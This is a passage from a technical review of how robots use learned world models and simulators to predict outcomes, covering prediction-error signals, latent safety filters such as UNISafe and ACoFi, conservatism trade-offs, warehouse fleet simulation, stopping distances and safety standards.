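In one version of the model, the predicted end state was 0.014 from the goal with the correct actions, 0.075 with no movement and 0.081 with random actions. In each of the other two versions, all three distances were the same to three decimal places. When a planner used the models, the first version reached the goal in 25 percent of attempts and the others never did. The two failed versions predicted end states farther from the goal than the starting state, because the part of each model that takes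 in the action had almost no effect.

A model that ignores the robot's action would predict the same future for a gentle pull on a carton and a violent one. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this fault if the robot's next action can usually be predicted from the scene alone. Engineers can test for it with little effort by changing the action and checking whether the prediction changes.

Some models do use the action they are given. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) tested three models and found that substituting a wrong action increased the prediction error of each. But changing an object's colour also increased the error, so an alarm based on prediction error might go off when nothing physical has changed.

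### Comparing a prediction with what happened

Once a robot has acted, its software can compare the predicted result with the actual one. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, studied this comparison on simulated robots, using two models that predict both a robot's actions and their results. Predictions usually matched results more closely in successful runs than in failed ones. A simple classifier using only this match separated successes from failures with a score of 0.77 for one model and 0.88 for the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

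Those scores cover only the tasks on which successful runs matched better on average, so they overstate how well the method would work on a new task. On some other tasks, including turning on a tap, the failed runs matched better. The robot had often stalled in these runs, and a scene in which almost nothing moves is easy to predict. A close match can therefore mean only that the model correctly predicted no movement, which could also happen when an arm is jammed against an obstacle.

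The comparison also comes too late to prevent an irreversible action. Ruan and colleagues therefore tried a version that, before acting, generates several possible actions with their predicted results and chooses the one whose result is closest to the consensus. This raised the average success rate from 66.6 to 67.3 percent on one set of simulated tasks and from 90.2 to 93.0 percent on another. The gains are modest, and the predictions could still all contain the same error.

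### Whether the errors are predictable

Hansen and Wang (2026) argue in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* that world models hallucinate, or make plausible but false predictions, mainly where they have too little training data. For example, a model given an unfamiliar maze may redraw it with the walls of a maze from its training data, so that every later prediction starts from the wrong layout.

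They trained a model on 200 simulated tasks and tested three warning signals that need no knowledge of the true outcome:

- how much a predicted internal state changes when the software turns it into an image and back again
- how much the prediction is still shifting in the later steps of its own calculation
- how much repeated predictions differ when they start from different random noise

Each signal had a correlation of about 0.80 with the actual error across about 9,000 sequences that the model had not seen in training. The sequences each lasted less than two seconds and came from familiar tasks. Hansen and Wang acknowledge that the result may not carry over to larger models or real robots.

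Researchers can also use the signals to choose where to collect more data. Hansen and Wang used software that sought out actions with a high warning signal to collect 50 runs for each of ten new tasks. After further training on these runs, the model's average planning score rose from 0.276 to 0.325, compared with 0.362 after training on the same number of runs by people or expert software. This exploration is harmless in a simulator, but on a real machine it would mean deliberately choosing the actions whose results are hardest to predict.

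Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found a case in which a world model's estimated uncertainty falls while its error grows. They studied a widely used type of world model that predicts internal states rather than images. They estimated its uncertainty by training five additional predictors and measuring how much these disagreed. They then started 50-step rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar states in four simulated movement tasks, using a physics simulator as the reference.

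When rollouts started from unfamiliar states, the five predictors disagreed strongly at first, but their disagreement soon fell to the level seen from familiar states, even as the predicted body positions moved farther from the true ones. Berger and colleagues suggest that the rollouts drift towards situations that are common in the training data, where all five predictors agree. The model also systematically predicted too much reward, apparently because the simulated body was performing well in most of those situations. Disagreement used as an uncertainty penalty of the kind *MOPO* applies would therefore be low just when the predicted reward was too high.

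The two studies' findings are compatible because Hansen and Wang asked which of many short predictions would be wrong, whereas Berger and colleagues followed the warning signal through longer ones. A drifting rollout might also pass the first of Hansen and Wang's checks, because a familiar scene survives conversion to an image and back even if it is the wrong scene. A cautious monitor would therefore act on the highest warning at any point in a rollout, even if the signal later falls.

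*MEND* (2026) presents a method for repairing predicted scenes. It searches for suspicious patches and adjusts them towards states that it identifies as valid. This could remove an impossible object, but the repaired scene can look valid and still differ from what the action would produce.

### Contact and friction in physics-based and learned simulators

Physics-based simulators also have trouble modeling contact. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) lists inaccurate contact physics and wrong friction values among the main causes of the sim-to-real gap, along with differences in lighting and texture.

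A modest error in friction can make a simulator predict the wrong outcome. The shelf planner described earlier gives every box a friction coefficient of 0.75, so a simulated box on a tilted board starts to slide at about 37 degrees. If the real coefficient is 0.5, the real box starts to slide at about 27 degrees. On a board tilted at 30 degrees, the real box would slide while the simulated one stayed still.

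An engineer who discovers that a simulator uses the wrong friction value can measure the friction, change that number and run the simulation again, or try a range of values. A learned video model usually has no friction setting to change. It may have learned realistic friction from recordings of real objects without anybody measuring it, but friction often can't be seen until something moves.

Learned models also make mistakes that a physics simulator largely rules out by keeping a record of each object. In a learned model's simulations of scenes from real-robot recordings, Quevedo and colleagues saw an orange vanish and another object change into something else. They suggest that the training videos contain far fewer images of contact than of an arm moving freely.

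Physics-based and learned simulators may also be least accurate on different tasks. Physics-based simulators are known to model soft objects poorly, and fluids are hard to calculate. Yet the learned models that Duan and colleagues tested generally did well at pouring water, while GE-Sim 2.0 and several others did worst at picking up fruit, which is solid. They suggest that this is because a large cup is easier to locate than a small fruit. Engineers therefore can't use the complexity of a task's physics to predict where a learned model will fail.

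Because Duan and colleagues tested video models and Badithela and colleagues tested physics-based simulators, neither study shows which kind simulates contact more accurately. Physics-based simulators are easier to correct but take more work to set up.

### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

An inaccurate simulator can still be useful if engineers measure its bias. Badithela and colleagues run a controller in many simulated situations, choose some of those situations at random and repeat them on a real robot. They then use the paired results to correct the simulated average:

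$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in\text{pairs}}(Y_i-f_i)$$

Here $f_i$ is the simulated score in situation $i$, $Y_i$ is the real score, $N$ is the number of simulated trials and $n$ is the number of pairs. The second term is the average difference between reality and simulation.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 900 of 1,000 simulated trials, and engineers repeat 20 of them with real objects. In those 20, the simulated robot succeeded 17 times and the real one 14. The correction is $(14-17)/20$, or −15 percentage points, so the estimated real success rate is $90-15=75$ percent. The real trials alone would have given 70 percent. The corrected estimate is higher because the 20 repeated trials were slightly harder than average in the simulator.

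How much the correction helps depends on how well the simulator predicts the outcomes of individual trials. If the real robot failed in every situation where the simulated one did, and in three others, the standard error of the corrected estimate is about 8 points, compared with 10 for the 20 real trials alone. Matching that precision without simulation would take about 33 real trials. If the real robot instead failed in five situations where the simulated one succeeded, and succeeded in two where the simulated one failed, the totals are still 14 real and 17 simulated successes, and the estimate is still 75 percent. But its standard error rises to about 13 points, so the engineers would have done better to use the real trials alone.

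Badithela and colleagues tested a real robot arm on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Each analysis used 60 paired trials and a physics-based simulator. For one controller, simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72, and using the simulator reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by more than 25 percent. For another, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20 percent. When the second controller worked only from three easier starting positions, the correlation was about −0.05 and the simulator did not reduce the number of real trials needed.

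In a check with up to 50,000 simulated trials, the most efficient version of the method stopped improving within about 5,000. More simulation could not remove the remaining uncertainty, because it was due to the limit of 60 pairs.

The method also assumes that the paired situations are a random sample of the ones the robot will encounter. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate random sampling, because most of their simulated objects came from a separate catalogue. A warehouse that changed its packaging would need new paired situations.

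The correction is much less useful for rare harm. If the simulator missed no injuries in 60 paired trials, engineers could be 95 percent confident only that it misses injuries in fewer than about 5 percent of trials. They also cannot run paired trials that might hurt people. They can replace a worker with a dummy or use empty cartons, but they must then show that the substitute behaves enough like the real thing.

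## Experiments with robots that predict an outcome before acting

Several research groups have run the same robot with and without a prediction step to test whether simulating each action first reduces damage, which the simulator's accuracy alone doesn't show. Prediction usually reduced failures, but it also made robots slower, and some stopped before finishing their tasks.

### A robot that simulates the robots around it

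*Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (Blum, Winfield and Hafner, 2018) describes an early experiment of this kind, run in a model corridor 2.2 metres long and 1 metre wide. One small wheeled robot had to reach the far end while five others moved about. To imitate pedestrians absorbed in their phones, the five drove straight ahead and turned only when their infrared sensors detected something a few centimetres away.

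About twice a second, software copied the positions of all six robots into a conventional robot simulator. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could try about 30 moves, each for 10 simulated seconds. For each move it predicted every robot's path, including how the robots would turn away from the walls and from one another. If another robot came within 22 centimetres of the crossing robot in the simulation, the software marked the move as dangerous. The crossing robot then chose the safe move that best advanced it along the corridor.

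For comparison, the same robot headed straight for the far end using only its infrared sensors. Over 54 real runs, it spent 25.2 percent of its time with another robot inside the 22-centimetre zone, compared with 2.0 percent when it used the simulator. Using the simulator lengthened the average crossing from 19.6 to 31.6 seconds because the robot made detours and sometimes waited.

Blum and colleagues also repeated the experiment in simulation, using the same program as both the robot's internal simulator and the world it acted in. The simulated robot spent 0.35 percent of its time in danger. The figure was about six times as high with real robots, so tests in simulation alone would have understated the danger, even though the simulator was well calibrated and the position data almost free of error.

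Prediction was unusually easy in this experiment because an external tracking system supplied the positions and the internal simulator ran the other robots' actual control code. No such code is available for pedestrians. The result also concerns near approaches rather than collisions, which the infrared sensors already prevented.

Looking further ahead would not necessarily make the robot safer. Over a long enough period, almost every move leads to some dangerous encounter, and a robot that avoided them all would be unable to move. Blum and colleagues also expect problems if two robots use the method at once, because each would wrongly predict that the other will keep going. Both might sway from side to side, like pedestrians trying to pass each other on a pavement.

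### How a latent safety filter works

A conventional simulator works well for wheeled robots in an empty corridor. It is much harder to write one for an open bag of sweets, which crumples as a robot arm lifts it. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, instead trained a world model on recordings of an arm handling a bag of Skittles, and built a safety filter on it. The filter is "latent" because it works with the world model's internal states rather than with measured positions and speeds. It checks each proposed action in four steps:

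1. An encoder compresses the camera images and the arm's own position readings into an internal state, $z$.
2. The world model predicts the next internal state, $z'$, that would follow from the proposed action.
3. A value function, $V$, estimates the best worst-case safety margin that the robot could still achieve from $z'$.
4. If $V(z')$ is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, a backup controller replaces it with the action that it estimates will keep the margin highest.

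The value function adapts reachability analysis, which finds the states from which failure is unavoidable. It starts with a safety margin for the present moment, $l(z)$. A classifier learns this margin from images that people have labelled as safe or failed, and gives a negative number once sweets are on the table. The value of a state is then

$$V(z)=\min\{\,l(z),\ \max_{a}V(z')\,\}$$

$V$ is the smaller of the current margin and the value of the next state if the robot takes the best available action $a$. Taking the minimum means that a future failure lowers the value of the present state. Taking the maximum over actions assumes that the robot does everything it can to avoid that failure.

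For example, suppose the arm has just yanked the closed end of the bag upwards. Nothing has spilled yet, so the current margin is 0.8. If even the best next action leads to a state with a value of −0.3, the current value is also −0.3 and a spill is already unavoidable. If slowing down would lead to a state with a value of 0.5, the current value is 0.5 and the arm can still keep the sweets from spilling.

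An exact solution is again infeasible, so Nakamura and colleagues approximate it with reinforcement learning, using only rollouts in the world model. This stage spills no real sweets, but the world model and the classifier have to be trained on examples of failure. The 1,300 recordings of the real arm include 150 in which it picked up the bag and spilled some of the contents. Engineers may not have comparable recordings of injuries or crashes.

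The filter can warn of failures early. In a simulated task, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one failed run, the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen over, but the value function was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Across 50 starting positions, the filter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36 to 20 percent, and the arm completed the task in all the other runs.

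Nakamura and colleagues also tested the filter on a robot handling a real bag of Skittles. They trained one controller on demonstrations with a sealed bag, from which it learned to lift the bag by its closed end, and then gave it an open bag. Without the filter, it spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often losing most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 of 15 runs, losing a single Skittle in three of them and 24 percent of the bag in the other. A second controller, trained to grasp the bag properly, spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter.

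These gains depend on the accuracy of the world model. In theory, even a perfect solution of the equation would guarantee only that the robot does all it can to avoid failure as represented in that model. The backup controller learns from the same model, so it shares the model's errors.

Gaps in the training data can make the filter too cautious or too optimistic. When Nakamura and colleagues omitted right turns from the recordings for a simulated car, the filter classified failure as unavoidable wherever only a right turn could prevent it.

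### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example of overly optimistic predictions. They trained a world model without any recordings of a simulated car entering a forbidden region. When they used the model to predict a path into that region, the imagined car jumped to a safe place outside it. A latent safety filter trained on such predictions would let the car drive into the region.

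Their filter, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. It measures uncertainty as Berger and colleagues do, by how much several additional predictors disagree, and counts a predicted step as a failure if the disagreement exceeds a threshold. The value function then steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations as well as known dangers.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, using familiar runs held out of training. This limits how often UNISafe flags a familiar step as unfamiliar, but not how often it makes the opposite error, because the calibration data contain no unfamiliar steps. The researchers also acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong in a familiar situation.

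They tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three while keeping the top block on the stack. The results cover 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent filter without an uncertainty check | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with a cruder uncertainty measure | 54% | 18% | 28% |

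The cruder measure does not separate a lack of knowledge from ordinary randomness in how the blocks move. The filter using it prevented slightly more failures than the standard version, but the arm completed fewer tasks than with no filter. Even the standard version overrode the main controller about 38 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for the filter without an uncertainty check.

In a test on a real robot arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 sequences of movements that had knocked down a Jenga tower. The tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the filter that had no uncertainty check.

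### The slippery-floor test

In *When World Models Lie*, John Cao and Somil Bansal use a simulated car to show how a filter like UNISafe can fail when its predictors make the same mistake. They trained a world model on 1,500 runs at normal speed, then added a slippery patch where the car travelled 1.5 times as fast. In the run they analyse, the car hit an obstacle with each of three existing filters: a plain latent filter, UNISafe and a newer method called ACoFi.

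UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the collision. The predictors had all learned the normal speed from the same recordings, so they all predicted the same wrong position. When Cao and Bansal mapped the score for different positions and directions of travel, it was not noticeably different on the slippery patch than on the normal floor.

ACoFi failed for another reason. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes how it adjusts a latent filter's threshold while the robot is working. After each action, ACoFi compares the filter's predicted safety value with one recalculated from the new camera image. If the prediction was too optimistic, it raises the threshold for later actions. But both values depend on a value function trained in the same world model. On the slippery patch, both were wrong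 but agreed for several steps, so ACoFi did not raise the threshold.

Cao and Bansal instead compare the internal state that the world model predicted, $\hat z_t$, with the state that the encoder infers from the next camera image, $z_t$:

$$e_t=\lVert z_t-\hat z_t\rVert$$

This error rose sharply when the car reached the slippery patch, because the images showed the car further along than predicted. The filter became more cautious and steered the car away from the obstacle. Harmless changes, such as a new colour, can also raise this error, but it measures the model's predictions against observed images. The other two signals mostly measure whether the model is consistent with itself.

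### A margin based on observed errors

Cao and Bansal use recent errors to set a margin $q$ around the next predicted state. Their filter searches within that distance for the state with the lowest safety value, and bases its decision on that state:

$$\bar V(\hat z)=\min_{\lVert z-\hat z\rVert\le q}V(z)$$

While the world model is accurate, the margin stays small and the filter rarely intervenes. As the model's errors grow, the filter accounts for worse outcomes and intervenes earlier.

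They set the margin by adaptive conformal inference. Ordinary conformal prediction might choose a margin that covered 80 percent of past errors, and it works if future errors come from similar conditions. The adaptive version corrects the margin as conditions change. It has a target miss rate $\alpha$, where a miss is an error larger than the margin, and it updates a working rate $\alpha_t$ after each step:

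$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\text{miss}_t)$$

Here $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ controls how fast the method adapts. The next margin covers roughly a fraction $1-\alpha_{t+1}$ of the errors seen so far. Cao and Bansal use $\alpha=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.05$, so each miss lowers the working rate by 0.04, which tends to widen the margin. Each step without a miss raises the rate by 0.01, which tends to narrow it. One miss therefore offsets four steps without a miss, so in the long run about a fifth of steps are misses, even if conditions change.

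That guarantee is weak over short periods. With these values, the actual miss rate after $T$ steps can differ from the target by up to $17/T$. Over 100 steps, which take less than 7 seconds on the real robot arm, the miss rate could be as high as 37 percent. All the misses could also fall in the one second when the robot is close to causing harm.

The filter also has a maximum margin, because states too far from the prediction may not be physically possible. This makes the theorem even weaker. With the settings used for the real arm, it guarantees with 75 percent probability that misses make up no more than 45 percent of steps, plus the same allowance of $17/T$. The filter may perform much better than this, but only the experiments can support a claim that it makes the arm safe.

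### The vase, the tomato and 480 runs

Cao and Bansal first tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 scripted runs, 1,286 of which failed. Some tests included only the model's ordinary errors, while in others the researchers changed the length of the model's time step or gave it outdated camera images.

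With ordinary errors, the new filter had the fewest failures of any method and a similar success rate. In one example, the plain latent filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover, while the new filter acted early enough for the arm to finish the task.

With the added errors, the new filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the plain filter or ACoFi. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but the arm often stalled because UNISafe classified so many states as unfamiliar that the backup controller kept taking over. The new filter also left more tasks unfinished than before. It could move the arm out of danger, but the main controller had not learned how to resume from there.

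In the hardware test, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and a throw counted as a failure if the tomato landed anywhere else. Cao and Bansal collected 20 successful and 20 failed sequences of movements in each of three conditions, then replayed each sequence with each of four filters, for 480 runs. They counted how many failed throws each filter rescued and how many successful ones it preserved.

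- **Ordinary throws:** all four filters rescued a substantial number of the failed throws.
- **Forceful throws:** the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan. The plain filter and ACoFi prevented few of these failures. The new filter and UNISafe rescued many, in UNISafe's case because the jerk was an unfamiliar action.
- **Outdated images:** the world model received camera images that were ten steps, or about two-thirds of a second, old. The new filter still rescued many of the failed throws, and the best of the other filters rescued half as many.

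The outdated images probably looked too ordinary to make UNISafe's predictors disagree, and the predictors did continue to agree in the example Cao and Bansal examine. The slippery-floor test makes this explanation plausible. But each condition had only 20 failed throws, so "half as many" means a difference of at most ten runs.

Some drawbacks of caution also don't appear in the replays. A recorded sequence continues whatever the filter does, so the arm cannot get stuck as it did in the simulation. The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, more than twice as long as the others but within the arm's limit of 67.

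Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive and say it gives no formal safety guarantee. The filter starts each run with its maximum margin, but after that a prediction usually has to be wrong before the margin widens. The simulated car had time to react because it slid some distance before reaching the obstacle. If the obstacle had stood at the edge of the patch, the first large prediction error might have come only when the car hit it.

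The theorem also assumes that the calibration runs resemble deployment runs. The filter can break this assumption, because its interventions produce recovery movements that may be missing from the calibration runs.

LUCID, a filter described in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), prepares for errors in advance. Its training allows for uncertainty in how objects will move, instead of relying on the average prediction. Tests on a real robot arm with a spatula replayed 50 recorded runs with each of three spatula surfaces. LUCID had fewer failures than an ordinary latent filter, which worked well only on some surfaces. However, LUCID can prepare only for the kinds of disturbance that its training covers.

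Most of these hardware tests used fixed arms, which can usually stop without falling over. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) extends the method to a walking robot, the Unitree G1, with a filter that uses camera images to avoid obstacles.

### How many safe actions a filter refuses

A filter that refuses every action prevents every failure, so a filter's failure rate means little without a measure of what the robot still achieves. In a simulated driving task by Huriot and colleagues, a car had 1,000 steps to reach as many goals as possible among obstacles. It reached an average of 5.92 goals without a filter, 1.16 with a fixed-threshold filter, and between 0.80 and 1.32 with ACoFi, depending on the setting.

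ACoFi reduced unsafe steps per run to between 20 and 54, compared with 140 for the fixed threshold and 287 without a filter. It improved on the fixed threshold with little further drawback, but both filters lost roughly four-fifths of the goals. The safety gain is also less certain than it appears, because a step counted as unsafe if the learned value function gave it a negative value, whether or not the car hit something.

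One reason filters refuse safe actions is that the encoder may discard the information needed to recognize them as safe. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, studied this in a simulated maze where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal and a block sits in a different place in each run. The ball's position and speed come from sensors, but the block appears only in the camera images. When a filter refuses a push, the ball brakes.

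The world model's encoder learned to keep information that helped it predict the next internal state, but it lost information about the block. Two scenes that differed only in the block's position therefore had almost identical internal states. A filter using those states had to make the same decision in both scenes, whatever its threshold, even when a push was safe in one and caused a collision in the other.

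Mootz and colleagues compared three sources for the filter's internal state. They calibrated each filter to accept about 2 percent of dangerous actions:

| Source of the filter's internal state | Dangerous actions accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's world model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% |
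| Separate encoder trained on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 percent of the reachable goals, but 37 percent of all runs ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11 percent with it hitting the block. With the separate encoder, the collision rates fell to 6 and 1 percent. Much of the performance lost to caution in this maze was therefore avoidable.

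The filter using the planner's world model also accepted 15 percent of the actions that were dangerous because of the block, which can't be seen from the overall error rate.

Stricter safety targets make filters refuse more safe actions. With the planner's world model, the filter refused 4 percent of safe actions when calibrated to accept 20 percent of dangerous ones, 30 percent when calibrated to accept 2 percent, and 67 percent when calibrated to accept 0.2 percent. With the separate encoder, it refused 4, 16 and 28 percent at the same targets. A poor encoder therefore adds the most refusals of safe actions at the strictest targets, which are the ones needed when harm is irreversible.

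These results come from one maze and one world model. Mootz and colleagues also calibrated the filters on random pushes, whereas a planner searches for pushes with good predicted outcomes, so the 2 percent limit may not hold for the pushes it selects. Some machines also can't safely brake when a filter rejects an action. In 2,500 simulated checks, the ball came to rest and touched nothing afterwards, but a robot carrying a full glass might spill it by stopping suddenly.

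### Checking the actions that a foundation model proposes

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-VLA*, built a classifier that checks the movements such a model proposes. It uses the instruction, the images, the robot's position and the next five movements to estimate whether those movements are acceptable, without predicting step by step what will happen. If the classifier rejects them, the model generates another proposal, up to a fixed number of attempts.

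Sun and colleagues tested the check in LIBERO, a robot simulator, with 10,000 runs on each of four sets of tasks. The check raised the average success rate from 30.8 to 37.6 percent. Choosing at random among several proposals gave no consistent improvement, so the gain came from the check rather than the extra proposals.

On separate test data, the classifier accepted 2.0 percent of bad proposals and rejected 4.9 percent of good ones. These error rates are not comparable with the much higher ones for the filters in the maze, because *Pre-VLA* counts a proposal as "bad" if another learned model gave it a low score. Such a proposal may be ineffective but not dangerous.

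The design also favours finishing the task over preventing harm. The check is off for the first 20 steps of a run, and if it later rejects every proposal, the robot carries out the one with the highest predicted score. For a robot whose mistakes are irreversible, having every proposal rejected would be a reason to stop, if the robot can do so safely. The average time per step also rises from 614 to 1,098 milliseconds, long enough for a real scene to change before the robot moves.

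## How working warehouses use simulation

Warehouse operators mostly use simulation for decisions where a mistake would waste time, such as where to store goods and how to route robots. To keep robots from hitting people, they rely mainly on scanners, speed limits and brakes, which respond to what is near the robot at that moment. Some companies also want to use simulation to show that robots will be safe around people, but safety specialists disagree about how much to rely on it for this.

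### What operators rehearse

Simulation can show that a storage decision would cause a traffic jam without delaying work in a real warehouse. *AI-Driven Digital Twin Framework for Warehouse Logistics Automation Optimization* (2026) describes a simulated warehouse with 16 racks, 500 products and four vehicles. Learning software assigns products to storage zones, the simulator calculates the resulting journeys and queues, and the software uses these results to improve its next assignment. The paper describes synchronizing the software with the simulated warehouse rather than a real one, so the system is a simulator that does not yet meet the National Academies' standard for a digital twin.

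A storage plan can look good in simulation because the simulator leaves out things that would disrupt it. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2026) criticizes earlier platforms for omitting work with several stages and orders that arrive during a run. Its simulator handles order scheduling and robot routing together, and can add random breakdowns and delays.

Developers also use simulated scenes to train robots to handle products. NVIDIA's *Amazon Devices & Services Achieves Major Step Toward Zero-Touch Manufacturing* describes this at an Amazon device factory, not a warehouse. NVIDIA, which supplies the technology, claims that the method minimizes the sim-to-real gap. However, the measured comparisons described earlier found large errors in contact between gripper and object.

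Engineers rehearse software updates and encounters with people differently, by running a fixed set of simulated dangerous situations and looking for failures. SafeWorld, a start-up that launched publicly in October 2026, sells such tests. Customers build situations from past incidents, safety standards and robot logs, and the software runs thousands of variations with simulated people who react to the robot. Customers can repeat the tests after every update.

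The result depends on how the simulated people behave. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (2021) presents a method that searches for unexpected behaviour that leads to danger, because critical hazards can stay hidden if engineers simulate only what they expect workers to do. Like a planner, such a search may also turn up errors in the simulator, but a tester who finds a false hazard loses only the time spent investigating it. No search will find a hazard that the simulator cannot represent.

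### Amazon's fleet models

Amazon has published measurements for a set of world models that predict robot traffic. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* explains why the company doesn't predict traffic by simulating the robots' known control software. Simulating a couple of thousand robots accurately and faster than real time would take too much computing power, and the fleet already uses all the available time to optimize its plans.

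*DeepFleet* (2025), a paper by Amazon Robotics, compares four models trained on records from the company's warehouses. The researchers used each model to predict 60 seconds of traffic at a time, then compared the predictions with what the robots had done. The test data covered seven days on seven warehouse floors that the researchers had excluded from training.

| Model | How it represents the floor | Average position error | Error in congestion delay |
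|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | Each robot and its nearest surroundings | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Graph-floor | A network of connected locations | 10.8 m | 14.2% |
| Robot-floor | Each robot and the whole floor | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | A grid of pixels | 25.0 m | 186.6% |

Congestion delay is the share of travel time that robots lose because other robots are in the way. If the actual delay were 20 percent, an error of 3.4 percent would mean a prediction of 19.3 or 20.7 percent, which is accurate enough to help manage traffic. The position error is much too large for predicting whether a robot will meet someone at a corner. The true position error may be even larger, because the researchers aligned the predicted and real paths in time before measuring the distance between them.

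The robot-centric model also can't predict collisions between robots, because in its rollouts each robot reserves the locations it is about to cross and waits if another robot has already reserved one. Its inputs describe robots, stored goods and fixed locations, but not workers, so a good score for congestion doesn't measure the risk of injuries.

The benefits to Amazon's operations are the company's own claims. Amazon Science reports a 10 percent gain in efficiency, which Amazon describes as a 10 percent improvement in the fleet's travel time. Amazon Science does not give the baseline for this figure. It also says that the models will first predict congestion, and that using them to assign robots to tasks is a longer-term goal.

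### Scanners and stops

A safety-rated laser scanner monitors a protective field, an area around the vehicle that engineers define in advance. If anything enters the field, a safety circuit stops the vehicle. This is called a protective stop, while an emergency stop is one that a person triggers by pressing a button. The scanner does not have to identify the object or predict where it is going.

Engineers grade such functions by performance level, from a to e, according to how reliably they work. For one robot arm, Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* lists the emergency stop at level e, with about one dangerous failure per 35 million hours, and the protective stop at level d, with about one per 5.6 million hours. These rates cover only failures of the stop function itself, not a protective field that is too short or a load that sticks out above the scanner's beam.

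### How much room a robot needs to stop

A vehicle travels some distance before it starts to brake and more while braking. At speed $v$, with reaction time $t$ and constant deceleration $a$, the total is

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), a presentation by the head of robotics safety at Amazon Robotics, proposes a design that is still in development. Its example robot travels at up to 2.0 metres per second and must issue a stop command within 150 milliseconds of detecting a person too close ahead. If the brakes engage as soon as the command is issued and slow the robot at 1.75 metres per second squared, the rate at which the quicker vehicles in the simulated warehouse accelerate, a robot at top speed travels 0.30 metres before braking and 1.14 metres while braking, or 1.44 metres in all.

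The person may also be walking towards the robot. The table assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second.

| Robot's speed | Robot's stopping distance | Distance the person walks meanwhile | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m/s | 1.44 m | 2.07 m | 3.51 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.44 m | 1.15 m | 1.59 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 m | 0.70 m | 0.84 m |

Negri proposes speed limits of 1.0 metre per second within 2 metres of a person and 0.5 metres per second within 1 metre. Both limits leave enough room under these assumptions. Another proposed rule is that the robot must always be farther from people than its braking distance, but this is enough only if the people stand still.

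A robot's scanner may detect a person too late for the robot to stop. If a robot travelling at 2.0 metres per second rounds a corner and someone is standing 1 metre ahead, it will still be moving at about 1.2 metres per second when it hits them. To avoid this, it has to slow down before the corner. A simulation of robot and foot traffic could help engineers find the corners where robots need to slow down, although a floor plan would reveal many of them.

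The size of a protective field also depends on a prediction of how quickly the vehicle will stop. If a heavy load or a slippery floor halved the deceleration, the stopping distance would rise from 1.44 to 2.59 metres, and a field sized for the shorter distance would be too small. Siemens' *Tecnomatix Safety Robot Manager* (2024) acknowledges that the company's simulation software for robot cells can't work out the path a robot will take during an emergency stop, so that information has to come from the robot's controller. But a vehicle's stopping distance is unusually easy to validate, because engineers can load the real vehicle, brake it on the real floor and measure the result.

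### What the standards require

ISO 3691-4 is the international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, which ISO (2023) defines to include autonomous mobile robots. According to Fabrico's *ISO 3691-4 Explained*, it sets out how these machines must detect people, control their speed and behave in spaces they share with workers. The testing company TÜV Rheinland (2021) explains that the 2020 edition divided the site into types of zone, with clearance and speed requirements that depend on whether the truck's detection of people is active. The current edition dates from 2023.

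R15.08, the American standard for industrial mobile robots, has three parts, which SupplyChainBrain describes as guidance for manufacturers, integrators (companies that install robot systems) and users. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* says Part 2 now requires a risk assessment of each site before installation. The assessment should consider site conditions such as uneven floors, overhead obstructions and narrow passages, which a certificate for the robot alone cannot cover.

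ISO 10218, revised in 2025, applies to industrial robots, mainly arms. One part covers the robot and the other covers the complete installation. The revision added guidance on robots working beside people, which ISO had previously published separately. One way to protect people is to keep enough distance for the robot to stop before contact, and another is to limit its force so that contact does not injure anyone. Limiting force may not be enough when the arm is carrying a knife or a heavy box.

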